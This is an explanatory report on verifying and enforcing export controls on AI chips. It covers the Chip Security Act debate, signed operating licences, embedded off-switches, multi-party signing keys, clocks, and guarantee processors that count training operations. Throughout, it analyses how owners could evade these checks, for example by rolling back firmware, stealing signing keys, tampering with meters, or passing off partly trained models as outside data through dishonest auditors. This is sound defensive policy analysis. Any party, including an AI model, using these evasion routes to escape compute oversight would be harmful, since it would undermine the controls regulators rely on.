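Sheng and colleagues receive the best grades because they assumed from the start that landmarks would give false information. The proposal receives an "examined" grade for reported times largely because it cites their protocol as its main defence against compromised landmarks.

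### The Chip Security Act and the feasibility dispute

A senator introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the US Congress on 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page. As of 3 December 2026, the bill had not become law, but its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had just backed a group of bills on chip sales to China. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety advocacy group estimates a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the proposed measures will pass.

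The bill permits facility inspections, company attestations or ping-based location checks, so it would not necessarily create a landmark network. An attestation here is a company's legal statement and requires no signature from a chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that one method would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose it. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill.

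Rehman, who has no legal background, also criticises the bill for calling the inspections "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move chips back before the inspectors arrive. The smuggler in the CNAS case shipped his chips only after fooling the inspectors, so he could have passed such an inspection.

The committee's text requires the chosen mechanism to verify diversion reliably "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the law is enacted. If ping-based checks were judged infeasible, the department might therefore choose inspections or legal statements instead.

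In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a conflicting account from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. He acknowledged that they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

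The association's claim that tracking may be infeasible is hard to reconcile with Fleet Intelligence, at least for cooperative customers. Its claim that the technology is untested is stronger. Sheng and colleagues considered dishonest landmarks, but estimated their effect by running simulations and discarding measurements from ordinary computers. These methods provide little evidence of how a network would perform if a chip's owner, a cloud provider and a host government worked together to deceive it.

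Some evidence suggests that ping-based checks would be affordable. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they were the cheapest of the permitted methods, according to Infobae's summary of the MIT Technology Review report. This seems plausible, since one landmark can check many sites, while an inspector has to travel to each one. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $12 million from 2026 to 2031 doesn't show whether the checks would be affordable, because it covers only government staff. The office doesn't count new licence conditions, including security mechanisms, as a cost that the bill imposes on companies, because exporters of advanced chips already need a licence.

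The bill would help the government find a diverted chip but would not let anyone switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to check that it has a valid licence before it could connect.

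## Licences, updates and the keys that sign them

An operating licence can make a chip useless after a location check reveals that it is missing. Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, proposed using both, with countries cooperating on licensing GPUs. A licensed chip stops by default when its permission runs out, so nobody has to reach it. This is useful because, as Petrie points out in his paper on embedded off-switches, there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

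Whoever holds the private key that signs licences controls the chip. So does anyone who can change the public key the chip uses to check those licences, and in some designs that is a different organisation.

### From request to expiry

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the process in enough detail to follow one licence from start to finish. For chip 4471, the hypothetical chip in Malaysia, it would work as follows.

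1. The owner reads the chip's device ID and sends it to the regulator, along with any details the regulator wants, such as the chip's location and purpose. An email would be enough, so the chip doesn't have to be online.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file containing the device ID, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. It signs the file with its private key. The chipmaker's servers could deliver the file.
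3. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the device ID is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense (a negative number would not), and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
4. The chip records the licence number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no further computation.

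The example licence in the paper allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under six days on a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second. Any remaining allowance disappears when the chip loses power. To keep it, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but its owner couldn't.

RAND's offline licensing is less severe, because an unlicensed chip still runs at 1% of its performance. The owner could probably save data or diagnose a fault at that speed, but 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of only 100 licensed ones. However, the limit has to hold for as long as the chip is running. O'Gara and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how owners could bypass such limits on current chips.

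The two designs also count different things. RAND suggested several measures, each suited to a different kind of work. For example, traffic between chips would indicate training spread across a cluster, while use of the floating-point circuits would indicate high-accuracy matrix multiplication. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they approximate time, which is easy to write into a regulation. He aimed only to turn chips on or off. He estimated that a firmware version would take about three months to demonstrate and six to make more robust, whereas new hardware would take two to four years.

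Both depend on security features that chipmakers developed for other purposes. RAND's warning about GPU protections applies directly to licensing. Nvidia built those protections for cloud tenants, not to resist an owner with physical access to the chip. O'Gara and colleagues, who include the lead author of the RAND paper, extend the warning to other parts a licence needs, such as counters, meters and permanent memory. Attackers would have more reason to target these parts once a licence depended on them, and a successful attack could do more harm. The review therefore calls for rigorous tests before anyone reuses them.

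### Old firmware and old licences

The regulator's signature on a used licence remains valid indefinitely, as does the chipmaker's signature on old firmware. A licensing scheme therefore needs some way for the chip to record which licences and firmware it has already accepted.

Rollback protection stops a chip from running firmware older than a set minimum version. The chip often records the minimum version number in fuses that it can blow but never restore, so the number can only go up. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, according to the product description that Petrie quotes. New chips could ship with the minimum already set to the first version that requires licences. Owners of existing chips would have to install the new firmware and raise the minimum themselves, and Petrie wants the chip to confirm by remote attestation that they have done so.

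The weak point is a flawed version that the chipmaker has already released. If version 8 fixes a serious flaw in version 7, a chip will still accept version 7 until its owner raises the minimum accepted version to 8. Petrie warns that owners of chips last updated before the flawed release could exploit it indefinitely. A regulator could refuse further licences to any chip whose minimum hadn't been raised. That would work for most flaws, but if the flaw in version 7 lets the chip run without a licence, the owner wouldn't need another one. One bad release could therefore let every owner who wanted to avoid licensing do so, and no later update would restore the licence requirement on their chips.

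To stop owners from reusing licences, the chip has to remember the highest licence number it has used. Ordinary flash memory isn't secure enough for this, because an owner could copy its contents and restore them later, even if the record were signed. Petrie suggests using spare fuses instead, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a four-year life could accept a new licence about every 15 days. With 30 fuses, the interval would be about seven weeks. A shortage of fuses would force the regulator to issue licences that last longer than it might want.

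Alternatively, the chip can generate a random number at startup and accept only a licence that includes it, as in the attestation exchange. The chip then doesn't need to remember past licences, but the regulator has to answer a new request every time a chip restarts.

Owners could also stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Under the firmware design, the regulator could ask for attested evidence that a chip had used its previous licence before sending the next one. This would limit the stockpile to whatever the regulator chose to issue in advance.

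### Thousands of checks on one chip

A physical attacker can concentrate on firmware as a single target, whereas Petrie's off-switches spread the licence check across thousands of security blocks. Each block generates its own random number, checks the signature on the licence that comes back, and keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. It also performs a simple but essential task, such as directing data left or right, and stops when the allowance runs out. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without disrupting their essential tasks.

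The blocks would use a small share of a chip's transistors. Petrie budgets 40,000 transistors for each block, nearly all of them for a compact signature-checking circuit of roughly 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Petrie designed the blocks mainly to resist a secret non-government project with a budget of about $1 billion, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a nation-state that attacks openly. His two papers describe overlapping classes of attack, which the following table groups by the assumption each would break.

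| Attack class | Assumption it breaks | Response in the firmware design | Response in the off-switch design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or outdated firmware | The chip runs only approved code | Secure boot and rollback protection | Fixed circuits do the checking |
| Reused licences | Each licence counts once | Rising licence numbers in protected memory | A new random number for each request |
| One licence on many chips | The licence fits only one device | A device ID that is hard to change | Each block has its own random number |
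| Meter tampering | The allowance falls as the chip works | Comparison of several readings | Redundant counters |
| Work that avoids the check | All important work depends on a licence | Checks tied to frequent operations | Audits of the chip's layout |
| Physical changes and induced errors | The circuits behave as designed | Tamper evidence where possible | Many separate blocks, placed beside essential circuits |
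| Backdoors | The product matches the honest design | Outside review of the firmware | Audits and imaging of sample chips |
| Weak cryptography | Nobody can forge a signature | None listed | Blocks that use different algorithms |
| Stolen signing keys | Only the authoriser can sign | Signatures from several regulators | Several signers, protected key storage, separate keys for batches |
| Lost signing keys | The authoriser can still sign | None listed | Backups in several places |
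| Broken communications | New licences arrive in time | Storage of several licences on the chip | Licences that last for days; emergency channels |

Thousands of blocks make most attacks on the chip itself much harder, but Petrie acknowledges that they don't help against a stolen signing key. A project with $1 billion to spend on 10,000 chips could afford $100,000 per chip, but it might do better to bribe somebody who works for the authoriser.

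The public keys are part of the circuit, so nobody can replace them after manufacture, and the chip holds no secret for an attacker to extract. Petrie suggests limiting the damage from a stolen signing key by using different keys for different batches of chips. But factories use the same masks to print every copy of a chip, so a new key would require at least one new mask, and the batches would probably be large.

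Petrie proposes adding blocks that each share a secret 256-bit key with the authoriser, in case quantum computers can break common signature schemes. Anyone who extracted one of these keys could unlock only one block, but the authoriser would have to keep a copy of every key. If all 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips used this method, the keys would take up 320 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop's drive.

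A third type of block uses no cryptography. The authoriser and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 that the block chooses at random. Petrie calculates that 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half of the secret, so an attacker would need about 2^25 guesses, which would take roughly a year at one per second. He presents the mixture of types as protection against attackers with unexpected abilities. The mixture could also protect against theft from the authoriser, but only if separate organisations held the secrets for each type of block, because a thief might take them all if one organisation kept them in the same building.

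The number of blocks also makes the signing keys harder to protect. Petrie's estimate of how many licences would be issued assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. For a million chips, that would require about 23,000 signatures per second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would be about 230,000 per second, or 20 billion a day. At the higher count, a power cut at a site with 100,000 chips could produce a billion requests at once. Unless one signature could cover many blocks, the signing keys would have to be in constant use on networked machines, which chipmakers usually avoid with their most valuable keys.

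### Approval by several signers

Both of Petrie's papers suggest that several organisations should have to approve a licence. In the firmware design, a regulator's stolen key would be much less useful if the chip required signatures from, for example, two thirds of the approved regulators.

That protection has a gap, because the regulators' public keys are in the firmware, which the chipmaker signs. Someone with the chipmaker's signing key could release a version that accepts licences from different regulators or doesn't require licences at all. Petrie mentions that an employee at the chipmaker could produce such a version. He recommends that chipmakers not decide who gets a licence, since they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing customers. Even then, they would still have the technical power to overrule the regulators.

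Under Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design, a device accepts a change to its rules, or to the code that checks them, only if "a sufficient number of pre-specified stakeholders" have authorised it. Engineers call this k-of-n approval, where *n* is the number of organisations with a signing key and *k* is the number that must sign. Different kinds of update could need approval from different stakeholders.

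As an invented example, suppose that five organisations hold keys and an update needs three signatures. Each key has a 5% chance of falling into an attacker's hands over some period, and the thefts are independent. The attacker can forge an approval with any three, four or five keys, so the probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. With a single signer it would be 5%.

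The result depends heavily on the thefts being independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of one event that exposes all five keys, such as a flaw in a security module that every organisation bought from the same supplier. The probability of a forged approval becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%, and the shared event accounts for about nine tenths of it.

A higher threshold makes forgery harder but makes a security fix easier to block. The next table adds another invented assumption, that each organisation has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign a needed fix.

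| Signatures required, out of five | Forged approval, independent thefts only | Forged approval, including the shared event | Needed repair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 41% |

When the shared event is included, requiring all five signatures instead of three hardly lowers the risk of forgery, but it raises the chance of blocking a repair from under 1% to 41%. The designers might still choose five if they considered only independent thefts. They would gain more by making sure that the five organisations used different equipment, software and suppliers.

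Refusals may not be independent either. Governments in the same alliance might withhold their signatures together, and a government that had found a way to exploit the flaw would have a reason to delay the fix. The calculation also leaves out honest mistakes. If all five organisations rely on the same review of an update and the reviewer misses a flaw, they will all sign the update, however many signatures are required.

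A flexHEG could also divide authority between pieces of hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a device with two security processors, each from a different bloc of countries, that locks down if their outputs differ. As with two-of-two approval, neither bloc could secretly make the device break the rules, but a fault or deliberate disagreement in either processor would stop the chip.

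### Expired updates and a fixed baseline

For international agreements, Aarne and Petrie propose consensus among a set of approvers as a starting point, with a supermajority as an alternative. Updates would have limited lifetimes, which the approvers could extend during a disagreement. A baseline set of rules would serve as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights.

Limiting how long updates last partly solves the problem of old firmware, because an owner who refuses to install new rules can't keep the old ones forever. However, the approvers then have to act regularly to keep the system as it is. If an update lasts a year and they can't agree on a replacement or an extension, every device eventually returns to the baseline, even if nobody wanted that.

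The baseline therefore matters most when cooperation has broken down. A strict baseline that stopped most AI work would let any government with a veto shut down everyone's chips, including its own, while a permissive one would give a government that wanted fewer rules a reason to block every renewal.

To work as a bill of rights, the baseline would also have to be code that the approvers could not change, since owners could hardly rely on rights that a majority could remove. But then nobody could patch it. If a researcher found a flaw in the baseline after the chips were sold, the approvers could cover it with an update, but the flaw would return whenever the update expired. An attacker who knew about the flaw would only have to wait for the approvers to disagree and let the update lapse, or cause such a disagreement. This is a reason to keep the baseline very short and to test it more thoroughly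 than anything else on the device.

The approvers might allow changes to the baseline by unanimous agreement. They could then repair it, but owners would have to trust that the approvers would never all act together against them. A single event that exposed every key would also expose the baseline to unauthorised changes.

### Replacing a signer or a stolen key

The organisations that sign licences or updates will change over the life of a chip. A government may leave an agreement, a regulator may close, and somebody may steal a signing key. The options for handling these events depend on where the chip stores its public keys.

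In the firmware design, if the regulator's signing key were stolen, the chipmaker could release an update with a new public key and raise the minimum version number so that updated chips could not return to older firmware. Honest owners would install the update and be protected, but a smuggler with forged licences would not. The smuggler's chips, which the scheme was meant to stop, would accept licences signed with the stolen key indefinitely.

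Embedded off-switches are harder to change. The public key is built into the circuit, so an authoriser that discovers a theft can't tell existing chips to reject licences signed with the stolen key. If it stops using the key, honest owners will receive no more licences. It would presumably continue to issue licences, which would no longer restrict the thief, until owners replaced the chips. Losing every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips that depend on it, because they can't accept a new one. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another place from which the key could be stolen.

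Requiring several signers reduces the urgency but doesn't remove the problem. In the example with five organisations and a threshold of three, suppose a thief is known to have one key and nobody can replace it. The thief now needs only two of the remaining four. With the same 5% chance for each, the probability of a forged approval rises about twelvefold, from 0.12% to 1.4%.

A partial solution for keys that chips can't change is for several organisations to each hold a share of one private key and compute signatures together. The chip receives a single ordinary signature. When one organisation leaves, the others can divide the same private key into new shares without changing the chip's public key. However, the old shares can still produce signatures if enough of them are combined. The method is only safe if the former holders destroy their shares, and nobody can prove that they kept no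 copies.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates, which would let the current stakeholders admit or remove members. However, an attacker who forged a single approval might replace all the stakeholders. The attacker's later updates would then all be valid, and the original stakeholders could not undo the change. Setting a higher threshold for membership changes than for ordinary repairs would reduce this risk.

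### Clocks and the length of a licence

Neither of Petrie's licensing designs requires a chip to track the date. The firmware design counts clock cycles, and the security blocks in the off-switch design count operations. This avoids one trust assumption, but it also means a licence limits how much work a chip does, not when. Under the firmware design, somebody could store a chip and an unused licence for three years and then use both. The off-switch design prevents this because the allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, and the random number in an old licence won't match a new request.

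FlexHEG rules may depend on real time. For example, a device can only enforce a one-year update correctly if it can track when the year ends. Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among their design goals and require the guarantee processor to have a reliable real-time clock. The device needs a battery to keep the clock running when the chip has no external power, or a trustworthy way to recover the time afterwards. An owner who could hold the clock back could keep old rules in force for longer, and one who could move it forward could make the device fall back to the baseline early, which would be useful if the baseline were more permissive.

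A trusted server could send the device signed messages containing the time. A signed message proves only that the time is at least as late as the one it states, because the owner could have delayed it. If the device first sends a random number and the server includes it in the signed reply, the reply must have been created after the request, so the error can't exceed the time the device spent waiting. The device still needs its own clock, running at roughly the right speed, to measure that wait.

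The time server would then hold another key worth stealing. A thief could use it to announce a date ten years in the future, making every licence or update that depends on the date expire at once. Devices would be hard to recover if their clocks could never be set back, but allowing clocks to be set back might also let an owner keep using an expired licence.

For the firmware design, Petrie suggests comparing several of the chip's internal clocks to detect tampering. This would reveal an attack on one clock, but not an attack on a timing source they all shared. This weakness is less serious when the chip counts cycles than when it tracks the date, because slowing the whole chip also slows its work.

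The best length for a licence depends on whether it is worse for smuggled chips to keep running or for honest owners' chips to stop. If a regulator refuses to renew weekly licences, chips in constant use stop within about a week, so a smuggled chip soon loses its value. But if the signing service fails for more than a week, honest owners' chips stop too. For off-switches, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore communications, and an emergency plan that could include satellite links or delivering licences on storage devices. O'Gara and colleagues treat the right length as an open question.

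Licences issued in advance extend the real delay before a shutdown. A regulator that gives each owner four weekly licences to avoid interruptions has to wait a month for the unused ones to run out, and longer if the chips aren't busy. A designer who wants both a fast shutdown and protection against outages would therefore have to make the signing service very reliable, most likely by running it at several sites, which again puts the key, or shares of it, in more places.

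### Grades for keys, recovery and clocks

The grades below apply to O'Gara and colleagues' section on offline licensing, Petrie's firmware paper, and the main design and threat tables in his paper on off-switches.

| Trust assumption | O'Gara and colleagues | Petrie, firmware | Petrie, off-switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of the licence-signing key | Named only | Examined | Examined |
| Replacement of a signer | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
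| Recovery after a key theft | Unmentioned | Named only | Unmentioned |
| The clock or meter that reduces the allowance | Examined | Examined | Examined |

O'Gara and colleagues explain how a signature prevents owners from counterfeiting licences, but not what happens if the licence provider loses control of its private key. They do ask how several parties could issue licences together. Both of Petrie's papers say that a stolen key would let chip owners generate their own licences, and propose multiple signers. The firmware paper quotes Nvidia's statement that the H100 supports key revocation, which could help with recovery, but doesn't explain how a regulator would use it. The off-switch paper suggests a separate key for each batch, which would limit how many chips a thief could unlock but wouldn't help the authoriser regain control of them.

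## Monitoring a chip's work with a guarantee processor

An operating licence limits how long a chip can run, but not what its owner does with it in that time. A regulator who wants to cap the size of training runs has to know how many operations went into a particular model, and thousands of chips may have shared the work. In the flexHEG design, a guarantee processor attached to each AI chip collects this information. If the work complies with the agreed rules, the guarantee processor signs a certificate, which the owner can show to others without revealing the model or its data.

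Petrie and Aarne list five sources of information that a guarantee processor could use. Each is reliable only under a certain condition.

| Source | What it could show | Condition for relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model's structure and the current state of the work | Nobody alters the data on its way to the guarantee processor |
| Instructions | The kinds of calculation | The accelerator carries out the instructions it receives |
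| Network traffic | How accelerators share a job | No traffic takes another route |
| Performance counters | Numbers of operations and memory transfers | The owner can't reset the counters |
| Power use | The type of work, and whether other measurements are plausible | Nobody has modified the hardware |

Current chips don't meet the condition for performance counters. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset these counters, which engineers use for debugging. They call for secure meters that an owner can reset only when the rules allow it, such as when a licence is renewed. Combining several sources would also help, because an owner would have to falsify all of them consistently.

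### The interlock

A guarantee processor could plug into a spare slot in the server and read the accelerator's memory from there. But the readings would pass through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify them.

They prefer an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. An owner can't send work around it, and it can block or encrypt whatever passes through. The *flex HEGs memo* had already proposed that executable instructions should pass through an interlock. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor inside one secure enclosure, so the guarantee processor only has to control what crosses the boundary.

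The main advantage is that the guarantee processor can record what enters and leaves the accelerator without knowing how the accelerator works. This would make the guarantee processor easier to adapt to accelerators from different companies, which might not want to share their designs.

The closer an interlock is to the accelerator's core, the more data it has to handle. An H100 can exchange about 3,000 gigabytes (GB) per second with its memory, 900 GB per second with other GPUs over NVLink (Nvidia's fast direct connection), and 128 GB per second with the rest of the server over PCIe (the standard connection). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that a separate processor beside the chip will be easier to build in the near term, and that a version inside the chip will be more secure in the longer run.

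For a first version, Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data-centre operators can already replace Nvidia's cards with their own, and modern cards handle up to 100 GB per second. However, data can also reach an accelerator without passing through a network card. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 GPUs exchange data directly over NVLink, and the network cards connect these systems to each other. A separate network connects to storage and the internet.

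A network card could therefore act as a true interlock only if the enclosure surrounded the whole NVL72 and guarantee processors controlled every connection out of it. They would then monitor the 72 GPUs largely as a unit. With a smaller enclosure, the GPUs could exchange data over NVLink without any guarantee processor recording it.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

Training a large model is mostly matrix multiplication, so a single accelerator's work looks much the same whether it belongs to a small project or a huge one. To tell small projects from huge ones, guarantee processors need information about which accelerators are exchanging data. Petrie and Aarne propose encrypting the traffic so that only declared members of a cluster can read it.

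1. The developer declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor uses this declaration to list the devices that will receive its data.
3. It gets their public keys from an external governance system, which also approves the connections, or from a local table.
4. It generates a random session key and uses this to encrypt all its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
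6. The recipients decrypt the session key. They can also check whether they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They use the session key to decrypt the data that follows.

As described, these steps don't include a signature on the message that carries the session key. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, so a working version would need some proof of who sent it. The optional check in step 6 might provide that proof, depending on how the designers implemented it.

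Some network switches perform calculations on the data they carry. They couldn't do this with encrypted data, so they would have to become flexHEG devices too, and the regulator would have to trust them.

Encryption takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations, and compare this with the 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit integer operations that an H100 can perform each second. For NVLink traffic, the share is

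(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3%.

| Encrypted traffic | Data per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB | About 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB | About 3% |
| Memory | 3,000 GB | About 11% |

The formula printed for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB per second, which would give 11% again. The stated result of 0.5% fits the correct bandwidth of 128 GB per second.

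These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits might be more efficient, but the estimates still help in deciding where to put the interlock. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. If computing power is a fair guide to cost, encrypting NVLink traffic would be acceptable under regulation, but encrypting all memory traffic would need high-level support.

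A less demanding option is to authenticate only a random selection of the data. The sender attaches an apparent signature to every block, but only some are real, and an attacker doesn't know which. This gives less protection because outsiders can read the traffic, and a few altered blocks might escape notice. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating the most important blocks, such as those containing operation counts.

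### Counting operations across a cluster

Under laws that rely on developers to report their own operations, a developer with its own data centre could claim to use 20% of its computing power for training and the rest to serve customers, while using all of it for training. It could also describe one long training run as several unrelated ones.

Petrie and Aarne describe a way for the interlocks to keep the count themselves. Each interlock has a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds.

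1. The accelerator is off long enough to lose everything in its memory, and then starts again.
2. The interlock creates a new session identifier for the accelerator and sets its count to zero. The count rises as the accelerator works.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. If both logs have an entry for the same session, it keeps the higher count.

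If *c*ᵢ is the receiving interlock's count for session *i* and *r*ᵢ is the count it receives, the new entry is max(*c*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ). The total for the data is the sum of all the entries.

Keeping the entries separate prevents double counting when data goes back and forth. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B. B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back to A.

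| Event | Separate entries | Single running count |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000; B: 1,000; total 3,000 | 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 |

With a single count, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000, even though B's 3,000 already includes A's 2,000. With separate entries, A's interlock already has A's 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000.

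The logs are fairly small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session identifier and 12 for the count, so a log for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes. A full record of every calculation would grow much faster, by 1 GB each second for 100,000 accelerators working together, Petrie and Aarne estimate. But sending even the 30-megabyte log takes about 0.3 milliseconds at 100 GB per second, which could slow down a cluster that exchanges many small messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices within the network could combine the counts of groups of accelerators.

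If an accelerator keeps working while its interlock sends a long stream of data, later operations might influence the end of the stream without appearing in the log at its start. The interlock can add a margin to the count in advance and stop the stream if the accelerator exceeds that margin. The resulting error doesn't build up, because other interlocks keep the highest count rather than the sum.

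The total includes all the work that could have affected the data, so it can be too high. If a developer runs two unrelated jobs on the same accelerators without restarting them, the total for the second job will also include the work from the first.

The total can also be too low. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that it may omit work an accelerator does on messages it never sends, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning. Suppose 100 accelerators each spend 1,000 operations on the same problem, and only the one that finds the right answer sends it on. The log would then show 1,000 operations, although the accelerators performed 100,000. The omission could be large for training methods that generate many attempts and keep the best.

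### Errors in the local count

Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock can accurately count its own accelerator's operations. They suggest doing this with performance counters, by examining the accelerator's programs, or by estimating from power use. If every local count were 30% too low, the total would also be 30% too low, and the guarantee processor would still sign it.

This assumption conflicts with treating the accelerator as a black box. An interlock can directly observe the data that enters and leaves the accelerator, but not the work done in between. A short program can repeat a calculation a billion times, so the amount of data is a poor guide to the number of operations. To count operations, the interlock has to rely on the accelerator's own counters, on the accelerator following its instructions, or on an indirect measure such as power use.

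A regulator could avoid this by assuming that each accelerator ran at full speed whenever it was on. That would require only a reliable clock and the accelerator's true maximum speed, but honest developers would use up their allowance on operations they never performed.

A more precise method would have developers declare each calculation as it happens. The guarantee processor would then repeat a random sample of them and compare the results. If the accelerator's output always matched the declared calculations, hidden work couldn't have contributed to it. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to check the work of one of the 192 main processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the total.

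Checking that small share could be enough to catch repeated cheating. If a developer falsified 1,000 equally sized calculations and couldn't predict which ones the guarantee processor would check, the chance of escaping every check would be (191/192)^1,000, or about 0.5%. A developer who falsified only ten would escape about 95% of the time.

The checks also require accurate readings of the accelerator's memory and a new language for declaring the calculations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the language and checking system would take about 20 person-years to develop. Their simpler counting method doesn't include these checks.

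A single compromised guarantee processor could cause a larger error than a single faulty counter. If it received data with a log showing 10^26 operations but passed the data on with only its own small count attached, every interlock that later received the data would start from the false figure. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar weakness in limits on cluster size. A few compromised devices could carry averaged training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate, which would be much cheaper than compromising every device.

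### Vouching for outside data

Training also requires data from outside the cluster. A developer could save a partly trained model, restart the accelerators to reset their counts, and reload the model as if it were ordinary data. The new count would leave out the earlier work.

Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock record the amount of outside data and its hash, a fingerprint like the one attestation uses for firmware. An auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, and signs a statement that people wrote the data that has this hash. Later, anyone can check that the hash in the log matches the one in the auditor's statement. Small amounts could enter without explanation, but the interlock would record them so that they couldn't add up unnoticed.

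The hash proves that the developer used the same data the auditor approved, but not that the auditor told the truth. If a dishonest auditor certified a partly trained model as human writing, the interlocks would count operations from zero and the guarantee processors would sign the result. With nine such false statements, a developer could combine ten runs of 10^26 operations into one of 10^27, and the final certificate would still show 10^26. The fraud would not require breaking an enclosure or stealing a key, and it would be difficult for others to discover unless they could inspect the original data.

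An honest auditor could also make mistakes. An auditor who checks a sample of a huge dataset might miss a model hidden in a small part of it. Text generated by an earlier model would be even harder to recognise, and training on it can pass on some of the benefit of that model's computation. A strict auditor might reject legitimate datasets because they contained AI-generated text from the internet.

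Another option is to accept outside data only after a delay. For example, the auditor would confirm that it saw the hash at least three months earlier, without judging where the data came from. A dishonest auditor could give a false date, but Petrie and Aarne suggest that a public blockchain, a shared record designed so that nobody can rewrite old entries, could replace the auditor. If a hash was on the blockchain three months ago, somebody must have had the data by then. A device without an internet connection would still need someone to supply a genuine copy of the record.

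The delay slows the developer but doesn't correct the count, because after three months the developer could load the partly trained model and restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 operations in steps of 10^26 would take at least 30 months. But ten runs have only nine waits between them, so the minimum is 27 months plus the time for the runs. The developer could also train other models while waiting. The final certificate would show 10^26 operations for a model that had used ten times as many, unless it clearly stated that it excluded earlier work.

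A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop separate clusters from training one model at the same time. Accelerators that train together have to exchange results constantly, so the delay would slow them considerably. An interlock with enough storage could impose this delay without an auditor.

Auditors would matter most while many accelerators still had no guarantee processor, because a developer could do part of the training on these unmonitored accelerators and bring in the result as outside data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work on the new accelerators.

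### Approving a cluster

If an external governance system approves each cluster, it could limit bandwidth or time, and regulators would learn before the work begins how developers have connected their accelerators. Petrie and Aarne regard this transparency as useful for international agreements. They don't discuss what a dishonest operator of the system could do.

The simplest abuse would be to approve a cluster larger than the rules allow. If the rules limited only cluster size, this would remove the limit entirely. A limit on operations would be safer, because the interlocks would still count operations no matter how many accelerators were used.

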